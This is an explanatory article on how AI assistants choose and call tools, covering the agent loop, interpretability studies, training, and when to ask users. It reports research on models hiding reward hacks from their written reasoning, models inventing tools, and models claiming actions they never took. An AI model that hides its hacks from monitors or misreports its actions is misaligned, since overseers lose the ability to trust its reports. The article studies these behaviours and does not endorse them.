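# How AI products let a model choose among tools: design, reliability and safety

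## What it means to give a model tools instead of features

Tool use means giving a language model, the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT and Claude, access to functions that run outside it. On its own, a language model only produces text. It cannot open a calendar, send an email or look up information that is missing from its training data. A product that relies on tool use supplies a set of these functions, and the model chooses which to use, and in what order, based on the user's request.

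Most software has fixed features. Developers program each action in advance and give it a button, a menu item or a command. A banking app with no button for splitting a payment cannot split one, however clearly the customer explains what they want.

### Tools, tool calls and the agent loop

A tool is a function outside the model, such as "send a message", that the model can ask the product to run. The model's information about it comes from a tool definition: a name, a description and a list of inputs. Lambert, in *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, prints several definitions in JSON, a common format for structured text. One in the same style for a calendar might look like this:

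```
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "description": "Change the start time of an existing calendar event.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": {"type": "string", "description": "ID from list_events"},
      "start": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD HH:MM"}
    },
    "required": ["event_id", "start"]
  }
}
```

To use the tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request to run one tool with particular inputs. The call is text and has no effect until the product's code finds it and runs the function it names. That code then adds the result to the conversation, and the model uses it to choose its next step. This cycle is the agent loop, and a model running in one is an agent. Lambert gives the loop in about ten lines of code. The program sends the conversation and the tool definitions to the model. If the reply contains no tool call,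 the program shows it to the user and stops. Otherwise, it runs each call, appends the results to the conversation and repeats the cycle.

Models read text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the context window is the number of tokens a model can read at once. The tool definitions, the request and every result so far have to fit inside it. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, a September 2025 guide for developers, gives the example of an address book. An ordinary program can easily check a long list of contacts one at a time, but a model that receives the whole list has to read it token by token, even though most of it is irrelevant. The guide therefore recommends a tool that searches contacts over one that lists them all. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, limits each tool response to 25,000 tokens by default.

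The company that makes an assistant doesn't have to write all the tools itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets outside services offer tools to AI products. A service runs a program called an MCP server, which supplies its tool definitions in a standard format and carries out the assistant's calls to those tools, so the same server can work with many assistants. A connector is a link between an AI assistant and an outside app, usually built on MCP. Some companies call connectors apps or plugins.

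### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "Move Thursday's meeting with Jane to next week and tell her why" to an assistant with five tools: `search_contacts`, `list_events`, `update_event`, `delete_event` and `send_message`. The product's code sends the model the five tool definitions, the request and today's date, which the model needs to work out which days "Thursday" and "next week" refer to. One possible run follows.

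| Step | What the model writes | What ordinary code does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A call to `search_contacts` with the name "Jane" | Searches the address book and returns one Jane, with her email address |
| 2 | A call to `list_events` covering Thursday to the end of next week | Reads the calendar and returns the events, among them a project review with Jane on Thursday at 2 p.m. and a board meeting at the same hour |
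| 3 | A call to `update_event` with the review's ID and a new time, Tuesday at 2 p.m. | Checks that the inputs have the right form and changes the calendar entry |
| 4 | A call to `send_message` with Jane's address and a short note about the board meeting | Sends the note |
| 5 | A sentence telling the user what has changed, with no tool call | Displays the sentence and ends the loop |

Every entry in the middle column is text. If the product's code blocked step 3, the meeting would stay on Thursday, whatever the model had written.

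Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. On another run the model might list the events first, find Jane's address among the meeting's guests and never search the contacts. Lambert notes that a model can also write several calls at once, which would work for steps 1 and 2 because neither depends on the other. In a worse run, the model could delete the Thursday meeting in order to replace it, and then be unable to do so because none of its five tools creates events.

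The model also filled in things the user left out. The user gave no reason for the move, so the model inferred one from a board meeting at the same hour. It picked Tuesday because the user was free then, but `list_events` returns only the user's calendar, so Jane may well be busy. Both guesses are sensible, but either could be wrong, and nothing in the right-hand column would catch the mistake, because `update_event` moves the event with the given ID to whatever time is in the call.

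A calendar app with buttons can get the same job done, but the user has to do the steps the model would have done. They open Thursday, find the meeting, drag it to Tuesday, type a reason into a box and press "Send update". This works only if the developers have built the dragging, the box and the email that goes out to guests. If they left out the box, the user has to email Jane separately. Handling the whole request in one press would take a "reschedule and explain" feature, with rules for choosing the new time and some way to get the reason. The five tools also cover "Which day this week has the fewest meetings?" and "Cancel Friday and apologise to everyone" with no new code, which is much of the reason to build products this way.

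### How it differs from voice commands and automations

Voice assistants of the 2010s, such as Amazon's Alexa, already acted on plain-language requests, commonly by intent matching. Developers drew up a list of intents, each a named action such as "create event", with sample phrasings and blanks for details like the date. The assistant matched the user's words to the nearest intent, filled in the blanks and ran the matching code. People could phrase a request in many ways, but the assistant could only perform actions on the list. With a "move event" intent, such an assistant might have managed the first half of the request about Jane, but it would have had no blank for "tell her why".

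A set of tools is also a fixed list, and for a request that needs a single call, such as "What's on my calendar on Thursday?", intent matching and tool use are nearly equivalent. They differ when a request takes several steps, because an agent can combine tools in ways that no developer listed and reads each result before writing the next call. In the run above, the note to Jane mentions a board meeting that the model learned about only at step 2.

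An automation can handle several steps, but somebody has to set them beforehand. For example, when a guest declines a meeting, an automation might move it to the next free slot and send a standard apology. It would still be an automation if a language model worded the apology, because the model doesn't choose what happens next.

Products now mix the two. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for 25 August 2026 describe tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel, or a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to code) changes. The trigger is fixed, as in any automation, but the model decides what to do next based on the user's written instructions. Any action that requires approval waits until the user has reviewed it.

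### A contract with one unpredictable side

Anthropic describes the change for developers as a new sort of contract. When one piece of ordinary software calls another, both are deterministic, meaning the same inputs give the same output. In the guide's example, the function call `getWeather("NYC")` fetches New York's weather the same way every time, even though the weather changes. A tool connects deterministic code to an agent that can respond differently from the same starting point. If a user asks whether to bring an umbrella today, the agent might call the weather tool, answer from general knowledge, or ask where the user is. The agent will also sometimes hallucinate (make something up) or misunderstand how the tool works.

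This kind of variation isn't always an error. Checking the weather is right if the agent knows the city, and asking is right if it doesn't. Answering from general knowledge is harder to defend, since no model has today's weather in its training data, though for Cairo in July the answer would nearly always be correct. Once the agent calls `getWeather`, the function runs as it always did, but the developer can no longer predict whether the agent will call it or with which inputs. How often the agent gets this wrong varies a good deal with the task.

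Giving a model tools instead of features changes how developers test their work. For a fixed function, a test can supply an input and compare the output with the expected one. For agents, Anthropic recommends testing whole tasks with a checkable outcome, and warns against tests that require one particular route, because several may be valid. The sample tasks in its guide show what "open-ended" means here. A weak one asks for a meeting next week with someone whose email address is already in the request. A strong one asks for a meeting with Jane about the latest work on a project, with the notes from the last planning meeting attached and a conference room booked. In the strong task, the user states the result they want and leaves the agent to look up the details.

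### From research to products

The idea is older than today's chatbots. Lambert traces it to systems from around 2015, such as Neural Programmer-Interpreters, a neural network that learned to represent and run programs. ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, had a language model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as looking something up, which is recognisably the agent loop. Toolformer, from Timo Schick and colleagues in 2023, could call a calculator, a calendar, a translation system, two search engines and a question-answering system. In June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its API, so developers could send function definitions with a request and get back a function's name and inputs as JSON. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. In Lambert's account, the next large change came with OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that made tool calls during long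 stretches of reasoning.

By late 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all offered assistants of this kind to the public. On 28 October, Google announced its newest step, the Connected Apps Platform (Mistry and Lowe, 2026, *Build and manage Connected Apps in one place*). Outside developers can use it to bring their apps into Search and Gemini, Google's assistant. It opened as a preview for developers in the United States, when Google counted more than 50 connected apps across the two products (Rao, 2026, *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search*). The platform's policy already bars misleading descriptions meant to get an app picked (Southern, 2026, *Google Opens Connected Apps Preview For AI Mode & Gemini*).

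Anthropic advertises more than 6,000 connectors and plugins on its *Claude Duet* product page, including Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack. That figure is not directly comparable with Google's 50 because it counts plugins as well as connectors. Neither figure is a count of tools, since one connector can offer many.

Claude Duet is an app in which the model monitors the user's connected apps, sends a brief each morning and takes on jobs such as scheduling meetings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (21 October 2026) announced it as a research preview, by waitlist, for US subscribers to two of the company's paid plans. Anthropic promises that Duet checks with the user before acting on their behalf. In a sample conversation on the product page, the user asks it to send a slide deck to an investor, and it drafts the email and asks whether to send it. Under that rule, the run about Jane would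 pause at step 4, and perhaps at step 3.

OpenAI first called ChatGPT's links to outside services "connectors" and then "apps", and on 9 July 2026 it moved its app directory into a new plugin directory, according to Composio's *What are Connectors in ChatGPT and how do you use them?* In current usage, an app connects ChatGPT to one service, such as Slack, while a plugin can bundle several apps with written instructions for a kind of work, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. Plugins use MCP, the same standard that Claude uses, and OpenAI's *Plugins* documentation describes building them from instructions, MCP servers and optional interfaces.

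On the same day in July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work. In *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job*, McNeal (2026) described it as an agent that gathers material from a user's apps and files and turns it into documents, spreadsheets and presentations. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, so the potential audience is very large. Users can choose a plugin themselves by typing @ and selecting it. If they don't, the model judges which installed plugins are relevant to the request, and ChatGPT uses those.

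## How a model decides which tool to call

A language model chooses a tool the same way it writes a sentence, by predicting one token after another, and has no separate part for making that choice.

### From definition to call

The product's code turns the tool definitions into text and puts them in the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and comes before the user's messages. In an example from Lambert, the system prompt tells the model that it may call one or more functions and shouldn't make assumptions about the values to pass to them. The definitions follow as JSON between a pair of tags. Anthropic's *Tool reference* describes a similar arrangement for Claude.

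For the request about Jane, the definition of `send_message` might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "send_message",
  "description": "Send an email to one person.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": {"type": "string", "description": "Email address"},
      "body": {"type": "string", "description": "Text of the email"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  }
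}
```

At step 4 of the run, the model might write this call:

```
{
  "name": "send_message",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "jane@example.com",
    "body": "Hi Jane, I've moved Thursday's review to Tuesday at 2 p.m. It clashed with a board meeting."
  }
}
```

A model produces a tool call one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software running the model picks one, often with some randomness, which is one reason two runs of the same request can differ. The software adds that token to the text, and the model predicts again.

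Special tokens mark where a call begins and ends. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen3, a family of open models. With written reasoning switched off, Qwen3 starts its reply with the opening token if it is going to call a tool and with an ordinary word if it isn't. The tool's name follows the opening token. The names of the calendar assistant's five tools begin with "search", "list", "update", "delete" and "send", so the first word settles which tool the model will call. The model then writes the inputs, and each token depends on everything before it, including the tool's name.

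The tool name the model writes has to exactly match one defined in the product's code. If the model writes `send_email` instead of `send_message`, the product's code finds no function of that name and sends nothing.

### Four decisions

The model has to decide whether to call a tool, which tool to call, what inputs to give it and when to stop. Each of these decisions can go wrong separately.

| Decision | Where it appears in the output | An error in the request about Jane |
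| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to call | The reply opens a call, or starts with ordinary text | The model replies "Done, I've moved it" without having called anything |
| Which tool | The name in the call | It calls `delete_event` where it needed `update_event` |
| Which inputs | The values after the name | It gives the ID of the board meeting, so the wrong event moves |
| When to stop | The first reply with no call in it | It moves the review and stops, so Jane never hears why |

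After results come in, the model decides again whether to call a tool, and the run ends if it doesn't. If it writes "Now I'll let Jane know" without making a call, the run ends and Jane isn't told. Asking the user a question without making a call also ends the run.

Some of these errors are much easier to notice than others. If the model gives an event ID that doesn't exist, the calendar returns an error, which the model can read before trying again. But if it gives the board meeting's ID by mistake, the call succeeds and the result looks just like that of a correct call.

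*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured needless calls, missed calls and wrong inputs separately. The study tested six open models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), mostly with reasoning off. When no suitable tool was available, the models made a call anyway 13.1% of the time on average. When the task required a tool, they called it correctly 68.9% of the time. These models are small by current standards, so the rates are weak evidence about today's leading assistants.

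The experiment also found that some errors can be detected earlier than others. The researchers could usually predict a needless or missed call before the model had written anything, using the activity of 16 or fewer of its internal units. Predicting wrong inputs took about 128 units and was less accurate, even though it used the finished call. By adjusting the model's internal activity only when a detector predicted an error, the researchers cut needless calls to 2.6% and raised correct calls to 83.1%. Pushing the model to make fewer calls in general would have made missed calls more common.

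### What developers can fix in advance

A developer can control whether the model calls a tool. Model providers commonly offer a setting with four options: let the model decide, require a call to some tool, require a call to one named tool, or forbid calls. For example, a medical product might require a search of its approved sources before every answer, and a product that drafts a plan for review might forbid calls until the user accepts the plan.

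One way to force a call is to write its beginning for the model. In some of their experiments in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started the model's answer with a JSON object that stopped where the tool's name belongs, so the model wrote a name next. The model then has to write a name even if no tool fits the request. Forcing a call at every step would also keep the agent loop from ending, because the loop stops only when the model replies without a call.

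Developers can also restrict the form of a call. A tool definition includes a schema, a formal description of the fields a call must have and the type of value each field takes. As the model generates a call, software can enforce the schema by ruling out any token that would break it. Anthropic's `strict` setting guarantees that tool names and inputs match the schema. It covers every kind of tool in the company's reference except sets of tools from its MCP connector.

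A call can match a tool's schema and still be wrong. The definition of `update_event` requires the start time to be a string (a piece of text) but gives the date format only in the description, so "Tuesday afternoon" would pass validation. A stricter schema could require a real date and time, but the model could still move the event to a Tuesday when Jane is away.

Wu and colleagues altered the internal state of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to make it pick the wrong tool. The model then produced calls that filled in the wrong tool's field but made no sense. Asked to translate "hello" into French, it wrote the name of a music tool and gave "hello" as the song. When the researchers pushed it towards a calculator, it gave `translate('hello', 'fr')` as the expression to calculate.

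### How training teaches tool use

Models learn to use tools after the main stage of training on large amounts of text. According to Lambert, the first step is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example runs. Each example contains tool definitions, a request, calls, results and a final answer. From these, the model learns the format of a call and the basics of picking a tool. Developers typically leave the results out of what the model learns to predict, because it is meant to write the call to `list_events` and not guess what is in the calendar.

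Hiring people to write such examples is expensive, so models now generate most of them. The examples also need to be varied, because users connect tools that were not in the model's training data. If this particular `update_event` was not in that data, the model has to work out how to use it from the definition.

In a second step, developers can compare whole runs and train the model towards the preferred one. Lambert recommends this for decisions about when to call a tool and when to answer directly. For tasks with several steps, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the outcome only after all the calls, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely.

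For the request about Jane, such a grade might check that the review is scheduled in a free slot next week and that Jane has received a reason. A run would still pass if it searched the contacts twice or guessed her address correctly without looking it up. A developer who cares about wasted calls or lucky guesses has to add checks for them.

The examples in the first step may affect how well tool use persists in the second. *PRIOR* (2026) compares training sets with low, medium and high numbers of tool calls per example. The examples with the most calls had much less reasoning before each call, which might teach a model to plan calls and use their results poorly. In the medium and high groups, the runs that still used tools after reinforcement learning had longer reasoning before each call than runs at the start. This is consistent with that explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the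 training sets differed in both the number of calls and the amount of reasoning.

### What reasoning adds

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and again after reading a result. That text goes into the context window, so it can affect what the model writes next. Between steps 2 and 3 of the run about Jane, a model might write that two events start at 2 p.m. on Thursday, that only one of them involves Jane, and that the user is free on Tuesday afternoon. It can then use those conclusions, as well as the raw list of events, when it writes the event ID and the new time.

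Reasoning can greatly improve how well a model completes tasks. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on tool tasks with two versions of reinforcement learning, which differed only in whether the model had to write out its reasoning before acting. The model's average reward on separate test tasks rose from 0.22 before training to 0.28 without the reasoning and 0.45 with it.

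Reasoning also takes time and uses tokens, so developers can often set how much of it a model does. Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini models recommends the lowest level for simple tasks that wouldn't benefit from more reasoning. A question like "What's on my calendar on Thursday?" is probably simple enough for that level.

### Does the written reasoning choose the tool?

The reasoning a model writes before a tool call may not be what produced the call. Suppose a model writes "The review clashes with the board meeting, so I'll move the review" and then calls `update_event`. It could have selected the call before writing this plausible reason for it.

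Researchers study how a model chooses a tool by examining its internal state, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's choice from those numbers. They can also change the numbers and see whether the choice changes, which is called steering.

With reasoning switched off, a model has to at least begin choosing before it writes anything. Gong and colleagues located part of this process in Qwen3-8B. They built pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which the first request led to a tool call and the second to an ordinary reply. They then averaged the difference in the model's internal state across 300 pairs to get a direction associated with tool calls. When they added this direction to the internal state on new "discuss" requests, every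 reply began with a tool call, and when they subtracted it on "write" requests, none did.

The same direction also worked on a tool for sending email and, less reliably, in long customer-service runs with 16 to 43 tools. In the customer-service runs, subtracting the direction stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it produced calls on 70.0% of turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text.

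This model called a tool by default. The average probability of a call was 0.85 for neutrally worded coding requests and 0.004 for requests with verbs like "discuss". The default came mostly from the template in the prompt that shows how to format a call. The model almost never called a tool without the template, and nearly always called one when the prompt contained only the template. Verbs like "discuss" mainly seem to suppress a call that the prompt has already made likely.

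Wu and colleagues tested whether changing a model's internal state could change which tool it picks. For each tool, they averaged the model's internal state over two or three requests that needed that tool. Adding the difference between two tools' averages to the model's internal state switched it from one tool to the other in 56–78% of pairs, across eight open models choosing among 15 tools. This never worked for near-synonyms such as `send_email` and `send_message`, whose averages were almost the same.

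The averages could also predict which tool a new request needed, but a separate program that read only the request did about as well. So a successful prediction doesn't prove that the model has already chosen a tool, because the averages may only reflect what the request is about.

Experiments on models that do reason have the same problem. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether two small reasoning models would call a tool. They scored the probes by AUROC, on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Before the models had written any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.95 in three. The early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. But when a model has a weather tool and the request is "What's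 the weather in Oslo?", anyone could predict a call from the request alone.

The steering results are better evidence that something inside the model favours a decision early on. With reasoning on, the strongest steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and the steering direction. Steering by a similar amount in an unrelated direction flipped none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool was `set_volume`. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same mismatch but justified calling the tool anyway and set the volume to 100.

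The reasoning in that example seems to have been made to fit the decision, and the researchers conclude that this happened often. But they steered the model both before and during its reasoning, so the altered reasoning may itself have helped cause the call. One of the two models could also run with reasoning off, and steering it was then less effective. On one test set, the strongest push towards calling a tool worked in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without, which suggests that the reasoning does more than justify a decision already made.

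Other experiments found that the decision formed later. When Ke and colleagues switched reasoning on, the best place to detect a coming error moved from the end of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar pattern in decisions about whether a model should intervene. Without reasoning, a probe could predict the decision from the prompt almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). With reasoning, the probe did little better than a text-only baseline until near the end of the reasoning, when its AUROC rose to 0.976.

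Together, the results suggest that a model often starts with a leaning, which its reasoning can strengthen or change. How much the reasoning contributes probably depends on how obvious the request is. "What's on my calendar on Thursday?" needs little reasoning. For the request about Jane, the model has to see the calendar before it can choose which event to move, so it must make that choice during the run.

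Even reasoning that affects a decision may leave out part of what drove it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which training acted directly on a model's written reasoning. The share of the model's reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) that it did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

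During the same run, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The run was small, was not part of any released model's training and didn't measure tool choice. But it shows that training can change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour, so a developer reviewing tool calls should check the calls themselves as well as the reasons given for them.

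Some reasoning may never appear in writing. In September 2026, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).

### Reasoning and invented tools

More reasoning doesn't always lead to better tool choices. A good way to test this is to give a model a request it has no suitable tool for. Yin and colleagues wrote requests for 296 tools, made sure each request could be answered only with its particular tool, and then took that tool away. In one version, the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a weather question. The right response was to say that it couldn't help. A second model judged whether the first had instead made up a tool or misused the irrelevant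 one.

| Model | Invented or misused a tool, with no tools available | The same, with only an irrelevant tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B before the extra training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| After reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| After reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
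| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Training that made Qwen2.5-7B much better at tool tasks also made it far worse at recognising when it had no tool for the job. Its general ability to follow instructions barely changed, so a loss of that ability doesn't explain the result. The rate of invented and misused tools also rose when the researchers trained the model to reason through school maths problems, which involved no tools. This makes it more likely that reasoning training itself plays a part, though the version with reasoning may also have developed a stronger habit of calling tools because it learned the tool tasks better.

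Turning on reasoning in an already trained model had a much smaller effect. When given no tools, Qwen3-8B with reasoning invented them in 5.4% of cases, compared with 34.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B without reasoning. The choice of model and its training mattered more here than whether it reasoned before answering.

Ke and colleagues found the opposite effect on needless calls. In their experiments, reasoning made models less likely to call a tool when none was suitable, but more likely to miss a call they needed. The two groups counted errors differently, which may explain some of the conflict. Ke and colleagues counted a needless call only when the model wrote one, while the judge in the other experiment could also count an answer that described a made-up tool and its result in ordinary text. A model could therefore make fewer needless calls and still make up more answers.

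Both sets of results show that a model can get better at using tools without getting better at recognising when none of them fit, so developers need to test both abilities. The results come from open models released in 2024 and 2025, which are much weaker than the best assistants of late 2026, so they don't show how often those assistants invent tools.

Yin and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem. Telling the model in the prompt not to invent tools helped only slightly. Training it on pairs of good and bad answers worked better, but made it noticeably worse at the tasks it could do. A product's code can catch some cases more easily by rejecting any call to a tool that isn't on the list, and a setting like Anthropic's `strict` prevents the model from making such a call. Neither measure helps when the model calls a real but irrelevant tool, or when it makes no call but tells the user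 that it has emailed Jane.

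## When to call a tool, ask the user, or do neither

An open-ended intent is a request that states an outcome but leaves out details needed to act on it, like the request about Jane. The model may get the new day, time and reason wrong if it guesses them, but answering questions about all three could take the user as much effort as moving the meeting by hand.

### What a request can leave out

Some requests contain an ambiguous reference, a word or name that fits more than one thing. The model can often resolve it with another tool. For example, if a user mentions Jane in a request about Thursday's event and the address book lists two Janes, the model can check the calendar to see whether only one of them is on the guest list.

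Other gaps are preferences the user hasn't stated, such as which day next week they want when several might do. Past behaviour can give a hint, such as a calendar with no meetings on Fridays, but sometimes only the user knows. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate phones, separates details an agent could infer from the user's history from those it could get only by asking. Agents succeeded more often with an added step that made them consider asking, but a larger share of their questions were unnecessary.

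Extra information doesn't help when the model has no tool for a task. If the user also wants a conference room and the model has no tool that can book one, it can only tell the user it can't and offer to do the rest.

The model has five possible responses to a request, and each can be a mistake in the wrong place.

| Response | When it fits | The error when it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call the tool | The details are clear, or a wrong guess would do little harm | The wrong Jane gets the email |
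| Look up the missing fact with another tool | The fact is in the calendar, the contacts or past messages | The user waits for searches that add nothing |
| Ask the user | Only the user knows, and the answer matters | The user has to answer something the calendar already shows |
| Answer from memory | The question is about a stable, well-known fact | The answer is out of date or made up |
| Say the job can't be done | No tool can do it | The model turns down a job it could have done |

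### A rule for acting or asking

Let p be the chance that the model's interpretation is right. If the model acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a mistake. If it asks, it costs the user some time and attention. Assuming that the answer would remove all doubt, the model should act without asking when:

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake < cost of asking

Suppose the model is 90% sure which Jane the user means, and count the bother of answering one short question as 1.

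| Action | Cost of a mistake | Expected cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write a draft to Jane | 2 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 1 | Act |
| Send the email | 50 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 1 | Ask |

The model's confidence is the same in both cases, but the stakes differ. Rearranging the rule gives the confidence needed to act, 1 − (penalty for asking ÷ penalty for a mistake), which is 0.5 for the draft and 0.98 for the email. An instruction such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" would therefore lead to needless questions about drafts and too few about emails.

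The model should normally look something up before asking the user, because a lookup is usually much less of a burden. If two Janes are equally likely, emailing one of them has an expected loss of 25. If checking the guest list then raises p, the probability of picking the right Jane, to 0.99, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and the model no longer needs to ask.

The rule is a simple case of what decision theory calls the value of information, which is the expected result of acting after hearing the answer minus the expected result of acting now. A question is worth asking if its value is greater than the loss from asking it. Suppose the question "Which Jane?" would raise p only from 0.9 to 0.96, perhaps because the user may answer carelessly. The question is then worth 0.06 × 50 = 3 before an email, which is still more than 1. As *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out, a question has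 no such value if its answer can't change what the agent believes, may do or should do. There is little point in asking whether the user prefers Tuesday or Wednesday if Jane is free only on Tuesday.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in guessing games where a model asked questions before naming an animal, worth 1 point, or a disease, worth 10. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best simple strategy depended on the penalty for each question. Asking until the model was 90% confident worked best at a penalty of 0.01 or 0.02, asking five questions at 0.05, asking until it was 50% confident at 0.10, and asking nothing at 0.20. Calculating the value of each question required no tuning and beat the best simple strategy at the three smallest penalties, but did worse at the two largest.

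Mistakes also do less harm when the user can easily correct them. A draft shows the user how the model interpreted the request, and the user has to reply only if that interpretation is wrong. Showing an email for approval before sending it has a similar benefit. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes the possibility of correction in its calculation. In one experiment with a small model answering ambiguous questions, letting simulated users correct the answers reduced the total number of clarifying questions and corrections with this method. The total rose with every other method compared.

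In a second test, their method planned cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of those preferences, compared with 44% for a model that earlier researchers trained to ask questions. It also asked only about a fifth as many questions as that model, and it scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked. The method had to ask all its questions before acting, though, so the test doesn't cover questions that come up partway through a task.

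### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule depends on a good estimate of p. If a model estimates p at 0.99 but is right only 90% of the time, it will send the email because it calculates an expected loss of 0.5, when the true figure is 5. Small errors in p matter most when the stakes are high, because p must then be close to 1 for the model to act. Dong and colleagues found that their models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where a wrong answer carried a greater loss.

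A model can also fail to notice that it is missing information. If it searches for "Jane" and uses the first result without noticing the second, it is in effect treating its choice as certain (p = 1), so it won't ask the user, however serious a mistake would be.

The penalty for asking can also rise with each question. The request about Jane could lead to five questions: which Jane, which meeting, which day, what time and what reason. Suppose that guessing each answer has an expected penalty of 1.5. If every question has a penalty of 1, all five are worth asking. But if the penalty rises to 2 for the second question and 3 for the third because the user is getting annoyed, only the first is worth asking. Dong and colleagues used the same penalty for every question and acknowledge that this is a simplification.

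Products can make questions less of a burden on users by putting several in one message or by offering answers to pick from. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, includes a case where the agent stops to confirm how the user wants to work and offers a set of options. When agents ask several questions at once, they sometimes match the answers to the wrong questions.

An answer from the user also becomes less useful as the work goes on. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete tasks and supplied the missing information at set points. The figures below show the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded for one group of tool-use tasks.

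| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that learns the goal late has already done much of the wrong work. Late information about inputs could even do harm, perhaps because the agent had to fit it into a nearly finished job. The figures are rough because they come from at most 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information. But they suggest that an agent should ask about the goal almost immediately and can explore for a while before asking about inputs.

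### How well models ask

Models from the first half of 2026 often failed to ask for what they needed. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks in nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify. In each task, the agent must get at least one fact or decision from a simulated user. For example, a user asks the agent to attach a workout note to an email, but has two such notes. Other tasks involve a decision the user must confirm or an impossible step, such as forwarding a message to an address that doesn't exist.

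The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7 and called the apps by writing code, completed 48.6% of the tasks and asked all the necessary questions in them. GPT-5.5 scored 41.8% with the same method. With ordinary tool calls, the two models scored 27.3% and 24.2%, respectively.

Most of the difficulty came from dealing with the user. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of the tasks when the prompt included the missing facts and 12.8% when the simulated user refused to answer. In the tasks they failed, agents asked only 37–40% of the questions they needed to, and more than half of the questions they did ask were not on the researchers' list of needed questions. Some agents noticed that a fact was missing and made it up.

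The harness, the program that manages a model's context and runs its tools, also affects how often the model asks the user questions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, in four harnesses. It took 48 tasks and made parts of each ambiguous or removed them, for 20,160 runs in all. On the incomplete versions, agents asked a question in 26.6% of runs in one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three. A developer may therefore be able to change how often an assistant asks without changing its model.

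| What the request lacked | Success when it was ambiguous | Success when it was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, such as which data is off limits | 33.7% | 0.0% |

With complete instructions, the agents succeeded 76.5% of the time. The figures in the table somewhat understate their performance, because a run that sensibly stopped to ask a question got no answer and usually counted as a failure. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the instructions left out the goal.

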